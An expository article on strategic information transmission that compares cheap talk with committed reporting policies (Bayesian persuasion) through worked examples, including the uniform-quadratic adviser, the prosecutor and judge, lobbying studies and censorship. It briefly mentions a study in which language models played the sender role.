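# Committed reporting policies versus cheap talk when adviser and decision-maker disagree

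## Talking freely and reporting by a fixed rule

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that studies what one party can learn from another when the two want different things. In its basic model, a *sender* knows a fact that bears on a decision, and a *receiver* has to rely on the sender's report to make that decision. Examples include a policy adviser and a president, a prosecutor and a judge, and a school and the employers who read its grades.

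Two versions of the model dominate the literature, and they differ in when the sender chooses how to report. In *cheap talk*, the sender sees the facts and then says whatever serves it best. In *Bayesian persuasion*, the sender commits to a reporting rule before seeing the facts, and the receiver knows the rule. This commitment can make advice worth acting on when the receiver would otherwise not believe it.

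### Two orders of play

The *state*, written ω, is the fact that the sender knows and the receiver does not. The *message* is what the sender tells the receiver, such as a number, a sentence or a grade. The *action*, a, is what the receiver then does. Both players start from the same prior belief about the state, and both care about how the action fits the state. Sending the message does not itself lower the sender's payoff, unlike the steps people take to convey information in signalling models, such as going to college.

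The standard example is the uniform-quadratic case. The state ω is a random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The receiver's payoff is −(a − ω)², so the receiver wants the action a to match the state. The sender's payoff is −(a − ω − b)², so the sender wants the action to exceed the state by a fixed amount b, the *constant bias*. A fall 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an adviser on interest rates. The adviser and the central bank agree that a weaker economy calls for a deeper cut, but the adviser always wants a slightly deeper cut than the bank does. The bank knows about this bias but doesn't know the state of the economy.

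The two timelines run as follows; the right-hand column condenses the one that Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, sets out.

| Step | Cheap talk | Committed reporting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nature draws the state | The sender chooses a rule from states to messages |
| 2 | The sender sees the state | The receiver learns the rule |
| 3 | The sender chooses a message | Nature draws the state, and the rule yields a message |
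| 4 | The receiver hears the message and acts | The receiver hears the message and acts |

In a cheap-talk equilibrium, as under commitment, the receiver correctly anticipates which messages the sender sends in which states. The difference, as Kamenica and Lin (2025) explain in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, is that cheap talk requires each side's strategy to be a best response to the other's, while persuasion requires this only of the receiver's strategy. A sender who talks freely must therefore have no message it would rather send in any state, after seeing that state, whereas a committed sender can follow a rule it would then prefer to break. Any pattern of reporting that meets the cheap-talk requirement also meets the persuasion requirement, so a sender who can commit never does worse than in the best cheap-talk equilibrium.

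### What a message does to beliefs

Write μ₀(ω) for the prior probability of a state and π(m|ω) for the probability that the sender's rule yields message m in that state. A receiver who hears m updates by Bayes' rule:

μ(ω|m) = π(m|ω) μ₀(ω) / Σ π(m|ω′) μ₀(ω′), with the sum running over all states ω′.

The listener's new belief, the *posterior*, is how often the state and the message occur together divided by how often the message occurs at all. The effect of a message therefore depends on when the adviser sends it. If an adviser says "the situation is serious" every week, whatever the situation, hearing it doesn't change the listener's belief.

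No reporting policy, free or fixed, can move a rational receiver's belief in one direction on average, because the posteriors, weighted by the probability of each message, average to the prior. If the receiver initially thinks an event is 30 percent likely and one message raises that belief, another message must lower it below 30 percent.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a distribution of posteriors "Bayes-plausible" if it averages to the prior μ₀, and they prove that for every such distribution there is a reporting rule that produces it. If the sender wants belief μₘ to arise with probability τₘ, the rule sends message m in state ω with probability μₘ(ω)τₘ/μ₀(ω). A sender who can commit may therefore choose the distribution of beliefs first and then calculate the rule, with the only restriction being that the beliefs average to the prior.

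In the uniform-quadratic case, the receiver's best action is the *posterior mean*, the expected value of the state given the message. The constraint implies that posterior means average to 1/2 under any policy. The sender would like every action to be b higher, but no policy can raise the average action, so the sender can influence only how closely the action tracks the state.

### Why an exact report fails and a vague one can survive

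Suppose a free sender with bias b = 0.05 is meant to report the state exactly, and the receiver believes the report. If the state is 0.40, the sender's ideal action is 0.45, so it reports 0.45 and gets that action. If the receiver anticipates this and subtracts 0.05 from every report, the sender adds 0.10 instead. The sender has a reason to exaggerate by more than whatever discount the receiver applies, so exact reporting is not an equilibrium for any positive bias.

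Vaguer messages can be credible. Suppose the sender says only "low" when the state is below 0.4 and "high" when it is above. The receiver then acts at the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.2 for "low" and 0.7 for "high". A sender who sees a state of exactly 0.4 has an ideal action of 0.45, halfway between 0.2 and 0.7, so it is indifferent between the two messages. In any lower state 0.2 is closer to its ideal, and in any higher state 0.7 is. The sender could still exaggerate by saying "high" in a lower state, but the receiver's action would overshoot its ideal by too much to be worthwhile. However, "high" covers a wider interval than "low", so it is less informative.

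Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, the paper that founded the literature on cheap talk, showed that in every equilibrium the sender divides the range of states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the state lies in. The maximum number of intervals falls as the bias b grows, and rises without limit as b approaches zero. In the uniform-quadratic case, an equilibrium with k intervals exists only when b is less than 1/(2k(k − 1)), as the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture states. The maximum is therefore two intervals when b is between 1/12 and 1/4, and three when b is between 1/24 and 1/12. At b = 0.05, for example, the finest equilibrium has its cuts at 2/15 and 7/15. When b is 1/4 or more, the sender conveys nothing. If the players settle on the finest equilibrium, the receiver's loss from the coarse reports depends only on b, and a short formula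 gives the amount.

The proviso about the finest equilibrium matters because the game usually has several equilibria. There is always a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender, who gains nothing by varying the message, sends the same one in every state. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns the state both players prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. That is a reason to expect them to play it, but nothing in the game forces them to.

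The interval form also holds without a uniform distribution or squared losses. In the more general set-up that Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) restate in *Noisy talk*, it is enough, roughly, that both players' ideal actions rise with the state and the sender's is always higher. The theorem stands, but its original proof had a flaw. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, gave a counterexample to some of the proof's statements and supplied a correct version.

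### The prosecutor and the judge

The possible benefit of a fixed rule is easiest to see with two states instead of a continuum. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, which has become the standard one, a defendant is guilty or innocent, and the prosecutor and judge both put the prior probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just decision and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

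If the prosecutor talks freely, he never gets a conviction. He wants one in both states, so he always sends whichever message gives him the best chance of it, and every message he uses must therefore give the same chance. The judge's beliefs after these messages average to 0.3, so at least one message leaves her at 0.3 or below, and she acquits when she receives it. Every message he uses therefore has zero chance of producing a conviction. Kamenica and Lin give this as the unique equilibrium outcome, in which the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits.

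Now let the prosecutor bind himself to full disclosure. The judge learns the truth every time and convicts the 30 percent who are guilty.

His best rule is to send "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for a randomly chosen 3/7 of the innocent ones. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, he sends "guilty" for all 30 and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. Half of the 60 defendants with that label are guilty, so the judge's belief in guilt on hearing it is exactly 0.5, and she convicts all 60. The other 40 defendants, all innocent, get the label "innocent".

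| Arrangement | Judge's belief in guilt, and how often she holds it | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0.3 always | 0% |
| Committed to full disclosure | 1 in 30% of cases, 0 in 70% | 30% |
| Prosecutor's best committed policy | 0.5 in 60% of cases, 0 in 40% | 60% |

In each row the beliefs average to 0.3, as they must. This constraint also limits the prosecutor to a 60 percent conviction rate. Each conviction needs a belief of at least 0.5, so if the judge convicts with probability p, those cases contribute at least 0.5p to the average. Since the average is 0.3, p can be at most 0.6. The fraction 3/7 is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, which comes from the formula for building a rule out of beliefs.

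If the prosecutor sent "guilty" for half of the innocent instead of 3/7, 65 defendants would get that report, and 30 of them would be guilty. The judge would then put the probability of guilt at only about 0.46, so she would acquit everyone. The prosecutor's best rule leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the convention in this literature is that she then does what the sender prefers. The result barely depends on this convention. At a rate of 42 percent instead of 3/7 (about 43 percent), she strictly prefers to convict, and the prosecutor still gets convictions in 59.4 percent of cases.

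The judge makes no mistake in her reasoning. She knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the rule to get convictions. She still convicts 60 percent of all defendants because, on the evidence in front of her, convicting them is as good as acquitting them. She decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, just as she would with no prosecutor.

The rule works only because the prosecutor cannot depart from it. If he could, he would also say "guilty" in the 40 cases labelled "innocent". The "guilty" label would then cover all 100 defendants, the judge's belief in guilt on hearing it would fall back to 0.3, and the judge would convict no one. Kamenica and Lin point out that a prosecutor who could commit to a rule, but whom the law barred from randomizing, would choose full disclosure and win convictions in 30 percent of cases. In this example, then, half of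 the rise from 0 to 60 percent comes from commitment and half from randomization.

### What the sender commits to

"Commitment" here means only that the sender fixes a reporting rule before seeing the state, the receiver knows the rule, and the message then follows from the rule rather than from a later choice. The sender does not have to promise to tell the truth. Under the prosecutor's best policy, 30 out of 100 defendants are innocent but labelled "guilty". The judge is not fooled, because a judge who knows the rule can work out the correct probability of guilt from each label. If the labels were "convict" and "acquit", which are recommendations rather than claims of fact, every number would stay the same.

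A sender who is bound by a reporting rule can still hold information back, and Kamenica and Gentzkow describe two ways to do so. In the first, the sender chooses how much to find out and must then report all of it. A prosecutor, for example, decides which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to hand over the results. In the second, the sender knows everything but has committed to a coarse report, as a school does when it uses only a few grades. The two are formally equivalent, but they require quite different institutions.

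The school case shows that an adviser need not always choose its reporting policy before learning the facts. Kamenica notes that a school may know each student's ability before it chooses its grading policy. With a large student body, this isn't a problem, because everyone knows the overall distribution of ability and the school has nothing to exploit. The public does need to know how ability maps into grades.

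The courtroom example fits the model less well, and Kamenica answers three obvious objections. The first is that a real prosecutor whose first test disappoints can order another, but a plan for follow-up tests is itself part of the rule, so the model can include it. The second is that no investigation uncovers the whole truth, but one can redefine the state as the result of the most informative investigation available. The third is that a real prosecutor might hide what he finds. Kamenica replies that a prosecutor will gladly share evidence against the accused, and that the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires him to disclose evidence in the accused's favour. The first two replies only redefine terms in the model, and they seem sound to me. The third holds only to the extent that prosecutors obey the ruling, and a judge who doubts that they do has reason to give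 less weight to a report of "guilty".

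## Measuring the loss under a constant bias, and why a bound sender discloses everything

In the uniform-quadratic case, a sender who can commit to a rule discloses everything, however large its bias, unlike the prosecutor, whose best rule hides part of the truth. The benefit of commitment depends on how much information cheap talk would have lost, so we measure that loss first.

### What free advice costs the receiver

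The receiver loses (a − ω)² and the sender loses (a − ω − b)². The receiver chooses the posterior mean as its action, so its average loss equals the *residual variance*, the average squared error in its estimate of the state after it hears the message. The residual variance is zero if the message always identifies the state. If the message carries no information, the receiver always chooses 1/2, and the residual variance is 1/12 (about 0.0833), the variance of a number uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

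Free talk usually lands somewhere in between, with the sender reporting only which of N intervals contains the state. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, use the model as a benchmark for language models that give advice, and they state the largest N that an equilibrium can have:

N = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, because a sender who sees a state on the boundary has to be indifferent between the two messages. In an interval of length ℓ, the receiver acts at the midpoint and its average squared error is ℓ²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the interval adds ℓ³/12 to the total. Adding up all N intervals gives the residual variance of the most informative equilibrium:

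1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The term 1/(12N²) is what the receiver would lose if all the intervals were the same length, and the term with b² is the extra loss from their unequal lengths. At b = 0.05, for example, the three intervals have lengths 2/15, 1/3 and 8/15, and the residual variance is 0.0093 + 0.0067, or about 0.0159.

| Bias b | Intervals N | Interval lengths, lowest to highest | Receiver's loss (residual variance) | Typical error (its square root) |
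|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 to 0.263, in steps of 0.04 | 0.0033 | 0.057 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 | 0.115 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 | 0.162 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.0352 | 0.188 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.289 |

Suppose the state is the interest-rate cut the economy needs, anywhere from 0 to 1 percentage point. An adviser with b = 0.01 wants a cut one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) deeper than the central bank does, yet the bank's typical error after hearing the advice is about 6 basis points. With b = 0.12, the two disagree by 12 basis points and the typical error is 19.

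Even a small bias therefore causes a surprisingly large loss. When b is small, N is close to 1/√(2b), and each of the two terms in the formula is close to b/6. The receiver's loss is then about b/3, which matches the table well up to b = 0.08. If the receiver knew the state and took the action the sender wanted, it would lose only b², which is far less than b/3 when b is small. At b = 0.01, the loss from vague messages is 33 times as large as that.

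The number of intervals, N, is a poor guide to how much the sender conveys. At b = 0.04, the lowest of the four intervals is only 0.01 wide, so the sender rarely sends that message. At b = 0.12, the upper of the two intervals accounts for about 96 percent of the receiver's loss. The residual variance reflects these differences in width, and it rises continuously with b even where N drops by one, because an interval's width shrinks to zero before the interval disappears.

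The losses in the table also hold only if the players settle on the finest equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel showed, under the further assumptions mentioned earlier, that the receiver's expected payoff in that equilibrium rises as the two sides' preferences become more similar. In other equilibria, the loss can be larger. At b = 0.04 there are also equilibria with three, two and one intervals, in which the receiver loses 0.0135, 0.0224 and 0.0833. Going from four intervals to three therefore barely raises the loss, but babbling would multiply it by about six.

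### The sender's loss under any policy

Even a sender with a large bias would commit to disclosing everything rather than to a rule that blurs the facts in its favour. This follows from a few lines of algebra.

Write e = a − ω for the receiver's error, so that the sender's loss is (e − b)².

1. Expanding the square gives (e − b)² = e² − 2be + b².
2. The average of e² is the residual variance, by definition.
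3. The average of e is zero, because posterior means average to the prior mean, so E[a] = E[ω]. The middle term therefore drops out.
4. The sender's average loss is the residual variance plus b².

Hasani Balyani and colleagues prove this identity for interval reports, but the steps above work for any policy, including random ones. They require only that the receiver respond to each message by choosing the true average state given that message.

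A sender that commits to a rule in advance can change only the residual variance, not the b² term. Disclosing the state exactly reduces that variance to zero, and any rule that leaves the receiver uncertain is strictly worse for the sender. Full disclosure is therefore the best committed policy for every value of b.

At b = 0.3, a free sender conveys nothing and has an average loss of 0.0833 + 0.09 = 0.1733. If it can bind itself to full disclosure, its loss falls to 0.09. A sender with b = 10, who wants an action of at least 10 when the state is never above 1, would also bind itself to tell the truth, because it would lose 100 instead of 100.0833. This sender strictly prefers disclosure, but disclosure reduces its total loss so little that a penalty for disclosing could reverse the preference even if the penalty were small relative to that total.

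Kamenica and Gentzkow reach the same conclusion and state more generally that the constant bias does not affect how the sender ranks any two policies.

Full disclosure here means that the receiver learns the state, whether or not the sender reports the true number. A sender who always reports ω + b discloses fully, since a receiver who knows the rule can subtract b. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the sender, the models mostly reported the state plus their bias, and a statistical receiver fitted to their messages removed the offset. At b = 0.04, the models' median loss was 0.00164, compared with the 0.0016 that the formula gives for full disclosure.

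### Why blurring the facts doesn't help

Because the average action is fixed, a rule can raise the action in some states only by lowering it in others.

Suppose b = 0.1 and the state is either 0.5 or 0.7, with equal probability. The sender's ideal actions are 0.6 and 0.8. If its rule discloses the state, the action is 0.1 below the ideal in either state, so the sender's loss is 0.01.

Now suppose the rule gives both states the same message, and the receiver responds to it by choosing 0.6. In state 0.5, this is the action the sender wants, so the sender's loss falls to zero. In state 0.7, the action is 0.2 below the sender's ideal, and the loss rises to 0.04. The average loss doubles to 0.02. The sender gains 0.01 in the low state but loses 0.03 in the high state, because squared loss makes a miss of 0.2 four times as bad as a miss of 0.1.

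The sender's bias is the same in both states, so the sender has no reason to favour one state over the other. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that, for a given average action, the sender and the receiver agree completely about which actions are better in which states. They disagree only about what the average should be, so vagueness just adds errors that neither wants.

### Why the sender would still break its rule

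The argument for disclosure only works before the sender sees the state. Afterwards, the sender cares only about the action in the state that occurred, no longer about the average action over all states.

If b = 0.05 and the rule is to report the state exactly, the sender loses 0.0025 in every state when the receiver trusts the report. By adding 0.05 to its report, the sender could cut that loss to zero in any state up to 0.95. Above that, even the highest report would leave some loss. On average, breaking the rule would gain the sender slightly less than 0.0025, as long as the receiver kept trusting its reports.

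A receiver who knows that the sender can break the rule won't keep believing it. The best they can then do in a single round of cheap talk is the three-interval equilibrium, where the residual variance is 0.0159. The sender's loss rises more than sevenfold, from 0.0025 to 0.0184. The freedom to take a gain of less than 0.0025 therefore increases each party's loss by 0.0159. Kamenica and Gentzkow attribute the failure of cheap talk to this temptation to raise the average action, and say that commitment frees the sender from it.

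In every state, the free sender would prefer the receiver to know the state exactly and then act 0.05 higher. It sends vague messages because they are the only ones it can send credibly.

When the bias is small, the sender's gain from breaking the rule is also small compared with the information lost. The gain is at most b², while the loss is about b/3. At b = 0.01 this is 0.0001 against 0.0033, and at b = 0.12 it is 0.0144 against 0.0352. A binding rule would have to prevent slight exaggerations in nearly every state, rather than an occasional large lie.

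### When the sender wants a different response to the state

So far the sender and receiver have agreed on how much the action should change when the state changes. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider senders who disagree with the receiver about this. Let the sender's ideal action be b + rω, where r is the sender's *responsiveness*, or how far its ideal action moves when the state rises by one unit. The constant-bias case is r = 1. An adviser with r = 0.7 thinks the central bank overreacts to economic news, and one with r = 1.5 thinks it reacts too little.

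The best committed policy now depends on r, and the reason comes from the same kind of algebra as before. The sender's average loss is E[(a − b − rω)²], which expands to

E[(a − rω)²] − 2bE[a − rω] + b².

Because the average action equals the average state, E[a − rω] is (1 − r)E[ω], which is the same under every policy. The two terms with b in them are therefore constants, and the choice of policy depends only on

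E[(a − rω)²] = E[a²] − 2rE[aω] + r²E[ω²].

Given any message, the action is fixed at the average of the states behind it, so the average of aω over those states is a². It follows that E[aω] = E[a²], and the expression becomes

(1 − 2r)E[a²] + r²E[ω²].

The sender's payoff, which is minus its loss, equals a constant plus (2r − 1) times the average squared posterior mean. That average is highest under full disclosure, where it equals E[ω²], and lowest under silence, where it equals the square of E[ω]. In the uniform case these values are 1/3 and 1/4. The sender therefore maximizes the average by disclosing everything if r is above 1/2, and minimizes it by saying nothing if r is below 1/2. If r is 1/2, the coefficient is zero and every policy gives the same payoff.

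| Responsiveness r | Best committed policy | Sender's gain from full disclosure over silence, (2r − 1)/12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Full disclosure | 0.250 |
| 1 (constant bias) | Full disclosure | 0.083 |
| 0.6 | Full disclosure | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | All policies tie | 0 |
| 0.25 | Silence | −0.042 |
| 0 | Silence | −0.083 |
| −1 | Silence | −0.250 |

The threshold is at 1/2 because the receiver's action moves one-for-one with the state under full disclosure and not at all under silence. The sender wants the action to move r units for each unit change in the state, and r is closer to 1 than to 0 when it is above 1/2. A sender with r = 2 also discloses everything, even though its ideal action is far from the receiver's, because hiding information would weaken a reaction it already considers too small. A sender with a negative r wants the action to fall when the state rises, so any information moves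 the receiver the wrong way.

It is less obvious why the sender goes to one extreme or the other. A sender with r = 0.6 might be expected to blur its reports so that the receiver responds about 60 percent as strongly as it would to the exact state. Blurring does weaken the response, but it also makes the action miss in ways that don't follow the state. Let ρ be the share of the state's variance that the policy reveals to the receiver. Along the best-fitting straight line, the action then rises by ρ for each unit of the state, and it scatters around that line with a variance of ρ(1 − ρ) times the variance of the state. Measured in units of the state's variance, the part of the sender's loss that the policy can affect is

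(ρ − r)² + ρ(1 − ρ) = r² + (1 − 2r)ρ.

The squared terms in ρ cancel, leaving an expression that is linear in ρ, so unless r is exactly 1/2, the best choice is either ρ = 0 or ρ = 1. Blurring tones down the receiver's response, but it always adds just enough scatter that it isn't worthwhile.

In the 2011 published version of their paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the result to a lobbying group that commissions a study to influence a politician. The state ω is the socially best policy, between 0 and 1. The group's preferred policy is αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is a fixed target above 1 and α is between 0 and 1. In the notation used here, r = α and b = (1 − α)ω*. The group commissions a fully revealing study if α is above 1/2 and no study if it is below. The extremity of the target doesn't affect this choice, because the loss it causes the group is the same with any study or none.

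For example, if α = 0.6 and ω* = 1.5, the group's ideal policy is 0.6 + 0.6ω. If the group were limited to cheap talk, it would convey nothing, because even in the lowest state its ideal policy is too high for a "low" message to be credible. If it could commission a study whose results the politician would see, it would choose one that fully revealed the state.

Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that this doesn't match observations of industry-funded studies, which often seem to favour the industry more than independent ones do. They suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be unable to commit not to distort the results, or that the real payoffs may differ from those in the example. The all-or-nothing prediction is therefore best read as a consequence of this particular payoff function rather than a general description of how lobbyists behave.

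Partial disclosure can return when the state has several parts. *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (Munif, Varma and Lasaulce, 2026) studies a sender who observes several normally distributed quantities and may want the receiver to respond differently to each. If the quantities are independent and the sender has a separate responsiveness for each, the 1/2 threshold applies to each separately. An adviser with r = 0.9 for inflation and r = 0.3 for unemployment would commit to reporting inflation exactly and saying nothing about unemployment. When the quantities are correlated, or the sender wants the response to one to depend on another, the sender reveals certain combinations of them and hides the rest.

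### Which assumptions matter

The results for the bound sender do not depend on the prior being uniform, because the derivations use only the fact that posterior means average to the prior mean, which is true for any shared prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow's result on full disclosure holds for every prior, and Munif and colleagues prove the 1/2 threshold, with a constant bias included, for a normally distributed state. In the cheap-talk table, however, a different prior would change the intervals and the losses, and the loss from silence would be that prior's variance instead of 1/12.

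The argument for honest disclosure requires the receiver to know the sender's reporting rule. If the receiver took every report at face value, the sender could commit to reporting ω + b and get its ideal action in nearly every state. The receiver would then act b too high, and the average action would no longer be fixed. Under cheap talk, credulity can instead help to reveal the state. Blume and colleagues describe work by Kartik and co-authors in which cheap talk can reveal the state fully if the range of states is unbounded and the sender either faces a cost of lying or has an audience that includes credulous receivers. The sender inflates its reports, but they still distinguish every state.

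The cheap-talk figures apply only if the receiver knows the size of the bias. Blume and colleagues mention a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the receiver is unsure of the bias. It has equilibria in which senders whose interests match the receiver's reveal sufficiently low states exactly. Knowing the bias matters less when the sender is bound. A receiver who knows that the rule is to report the state exactly does not need to know b, but would need to if the rule were to report the state plus the bias. It also matters that the bias is the same in every state, because a bias that varies with the state changes the sender's responsiveness, and the answer then depends on r.

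Both parties also need the same prior. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that when two people have different priors, each expects more information to bring the other's belief closer to their own, on average. Suppose the receiver thinks the average state is 0.5 and the sender thinks it is 0.4. The sender then expects full disclosure to lower the average action by 0.1. This gives a sender with an upward bias a reason to stay silent, which the proof above does not allow for.

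Messages must also be free. Munif and colleagues show that when signals are costly and the channel is noisy, communication breaks down completely once the cost exceeds a threshold that depends on the channel's quality and on how much the two sides' desired responses differ.

The assumption of quadratic loss is the most restrictive. It makes the receiver's best action equal to the posterior mean. Munif and colleagues note that a receiver who minimised the absolute error instead would respond differently and the threshold would move. Such a receiver chooses the median of the states behind a message, and the average of these medians can change with the reporting rule. Suppose a rule discloses the middle half of the range exactly and sends one message for all of the top quarter and nearly all of the bottom quarter. The median state behind that message is just above 0.75, so the average action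 rises from 0.5 to about 0.625. A sender who only wanted higher actions would prefer this rule to full disclosure.

The sender's quadratic loss grows smoothly with the distance between the decision and the one he wants. The prosecutor's payoff instead jumps at a single level of the judge's belief, so he gains nothing from making the judge more certain than that, and full disclosure is not his best rule.

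## Finding the best fixed rule when full disclosure does not suit the sender

Many senders care only about the receiver's estimate of the state. A school wants employers to think well of its graduates, and a company wants buyers to think well of its product, whatever the truth. Let m be the receiver's estimate (the posterior mean) and v(m) the sender's payoff. The best rule for a sender who can commit is the one with the highest average v(m), and it depends mostly on how v curves.

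Some payoffs that also depend on the state reduce to this form. For the quadratic senders of the previous section, v(m) is (2r − 1)m² plus a constant that does not depend on the rule.

### What the curvature implies

Suppose the states 0.4 and 0.6 are equally likely. If the rule discloses the state, the sender gets v(0.4) half the time and v(0.6) the other half. If it sends the same message in both states, the sender gets v(0.5) for certain. Disclosure is therefore a gamble on the receiver's estimate. It helps the sender when v is convex (its slope rises with m) and hurts the sender when v is concave (its slope falls with m).

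This gives a procedure for finding the best rule:

1. Write down v(m).
2. If v is convex over the whole range, disclose every state.
3. If v is concave over the whole range, disclose nothing.
4. If v is convex in some places and concave in others, work out which states should share a message, and then check that no other rule does better.

Kamenica and Gentzkow proved steps 2 and 3. These steps also explain the all-or-nothing result for quadratic senders, because (2r − 1)m² is convex when r is above 1/2 and concave when r is below it. Step 4 takes the most work.

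### Two states

With only two states, a graph shows the best rule, whatever the shape of the sender's payoff. The horizontal axis is the probability the receiver assigns to one of the states, and the vertical axis is the sender's payoff at that belief. A rule with two messages leads to two beliefs, one on each side of the prior. The sender's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the payoffs at those two beliefs. The best rule uses the pair of beliefs whose line is highest at the prior.

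The highest line's height at each possible prior traces out the smallest concave curve that never falls below the payoff, which economists call the *concavification* of the payoff. The curve's height at the prior is the most the sender can get. If the curve lies above the payoff there, the best rule leads the decision-maker to the beliefs at the ends of the straight segment.

The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the judge's belief in guilt is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Its concavification rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.3, the concavification equals 0.6, which is the conviction rate under the prosecutor's best rule. That rule produces the two beliefs at the ends of the rising segment, 0 and 0.5.

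With three possible states of the world, the graph becomes a surface, and with more than three it can't be drawn. Kamenica traces the method to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who worked on arms control for the US government from 1966 to 1968. One concern was that the American negotiating strategy might reveal to the Russians what the US arsenal contained.

### Why a continuous state is harder

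When the state is a number between 0 and 1, concavifying v(m) usually overstates what the sender can achieve. Every distribution of *beliefs* that averages to the prior is feasible, but some distributions of posterior *means* that average to the prior mean are not.

Suppose the state is uniform on [0, 1] and the receiver acts only if its estimate is at least 0.7. The sender gets 1 if the receiver acts and 0 otherwise. The concavification of this payoff has a height of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, at the prior mean of 0.5. To reach that height, the receiver's estimate would have to be 0.7 in 5/7 of cases and exactly 0 in the other 2/7. This is impossible because an estimate of 0 requires the receiver to be sure that the state is 0, and the state is 0 with probability zero.

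The feasible distributions are the *mean-preserving contractions* of the prior. When a rule gives several states the same message, the receiver replaces each of them with their average, which narrows the distribution without changing its mean. Conversely, for every distribution that such averaging can produce from the prior, there is a rule that generates it. Wang (2026), in *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion*, credits this link to Blackwell (1953) and Strassen (1965).

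There is an exact test, which Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling*, state along with their own results. Let F(x) be the prior probability that the state is at most x, and G(x) the probability that the receiver's estimate is at most x. Then G is feasible if and only if

∫₀ˣ G(t) dt ≤ ∫₀ˣ F(t) dt for every x, with equality at x = 1.

With a uniform prior, the right-hand side is x²/2. The impossible distribution above fails the test at x = 0.1. Its G equals 2/7 everywhere below 0.7, so the left-hand side is about 0.029, while the right-hand side is 0.005.

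The concavification of v is still an upper limit on the sender's payoff. Kamenica notes that if the concavification lies strictly above v at the prior mean, saying nothing cannot be the best rule.

### A receiver with a known threshold

In the threshold example, full disclosure produces action whenever the state is at least 0.7, which is 30 percent of the time. The sender can double this to 60 percent by sending the same message for every state from 0.4 to 1. Those states average 0.7, so the receiver acts on the message. The receiver does not act in states below 0.4, whether the rule reveals them exactly or groups them together.

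No rule can do better. If the receiver acts with probability p, the states in which it acts must average at least 0.7. The highest possible average is 1 − p/2, reached when those states are the top p of the range. This is at least 0.7 only if p ≤ 0.6.

Under cheap talk, the receiver never acts. The sender wants action in every state, so the receiver ignores its messages and relies on the prior mean of 0.5, which is below the threshold. The judge always acquits for the same reason when the prosecutor talks freely.

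Like the prosecutor's rule, this one leaves the receiver exactly indifferent. If the designer has misjudged the threshold and it is really 0.71, the receiver never acts on the message and the sender's payoff drops from 0.6 to zero. If the rule had pooled the states from 0.42 up, the receiver would have acted 58 percent of the time with either threshold.

Such knife edges are typical when the receiver has few actions to choose from. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) shows that some optimal policy uses only the corners of the sets of beliefs at which each action is best. At a corner, the receiver is indifferent between actions or has ruled out some of the states. Anyone who has to estimate the receiver's threshold is therefore safer giving up a little of the predicted payoff for a margin of error.

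### A receiver with an uncertain threshold

A sender that is unsure of the receiver's threshold can build that uncertainty into v. In *Censorship as optimal persuasion* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2022), the receiver chooses between accepting a proposal and keeping an outside option whose value only the receiver knows. It accepts if its estimate of the proposal's value, m, is at least the option's value. The sender's payoff v(m) is then the probability that the option is worth m or less.

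Suppose that the option is worth between 0 and 1 and that values near the middle are the most likely, with density 6x(1 − x). Then

v(m) = 3m² − 2m³.

This curve is S-shaped, convex up to m = 0.5 and concave above, so the sender would like to reveal low states and pool high ones. The natural candidate is upper censorship, which reveals states below a cutoff c and sends the same message for all higher states. If the state is uniformly distributed, that message leads to an estimate of m = (1 + c)/2.

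Raising the cutoff slightly has two effects. The states that leave the pool now produce an estimate of c instead of m, so the sender loses v(m) − v(c) on each of them. The estimate for the remaining pool rises by half as much as the cutoff did. The pool has probability 1 − c, so the sender gains v′(m)(1 − c)/2 for each unit by which the cutoff rises, which is the same as v′(m)(m − c). At the best cutoff the two effects balance:

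v(m) − v(c) = v′(m)(m − c).

On a graph, this means that the tangent to v at the pool's estimate meets the curve again at the cutoff. Kolotilin and colleagues derive the same condition for any prior with a density.

To solve it for v(m) = 3m² − 2m³, divide both sides by m − c:

3(m + c) − 2(m² + mc + c²) = 6m − 6m².

This simplifies to 2m + c = 3/2. Substituting m = (1 + c)/2 gives 1 + 2c = 3/2, so c = 0.25 and m = 0.625. The best rule of this kind reveals states below 0.25 and pools the rest.

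| Cutoff c | Estimate for the pool | Sender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (silence) | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.518 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.526 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.516 |
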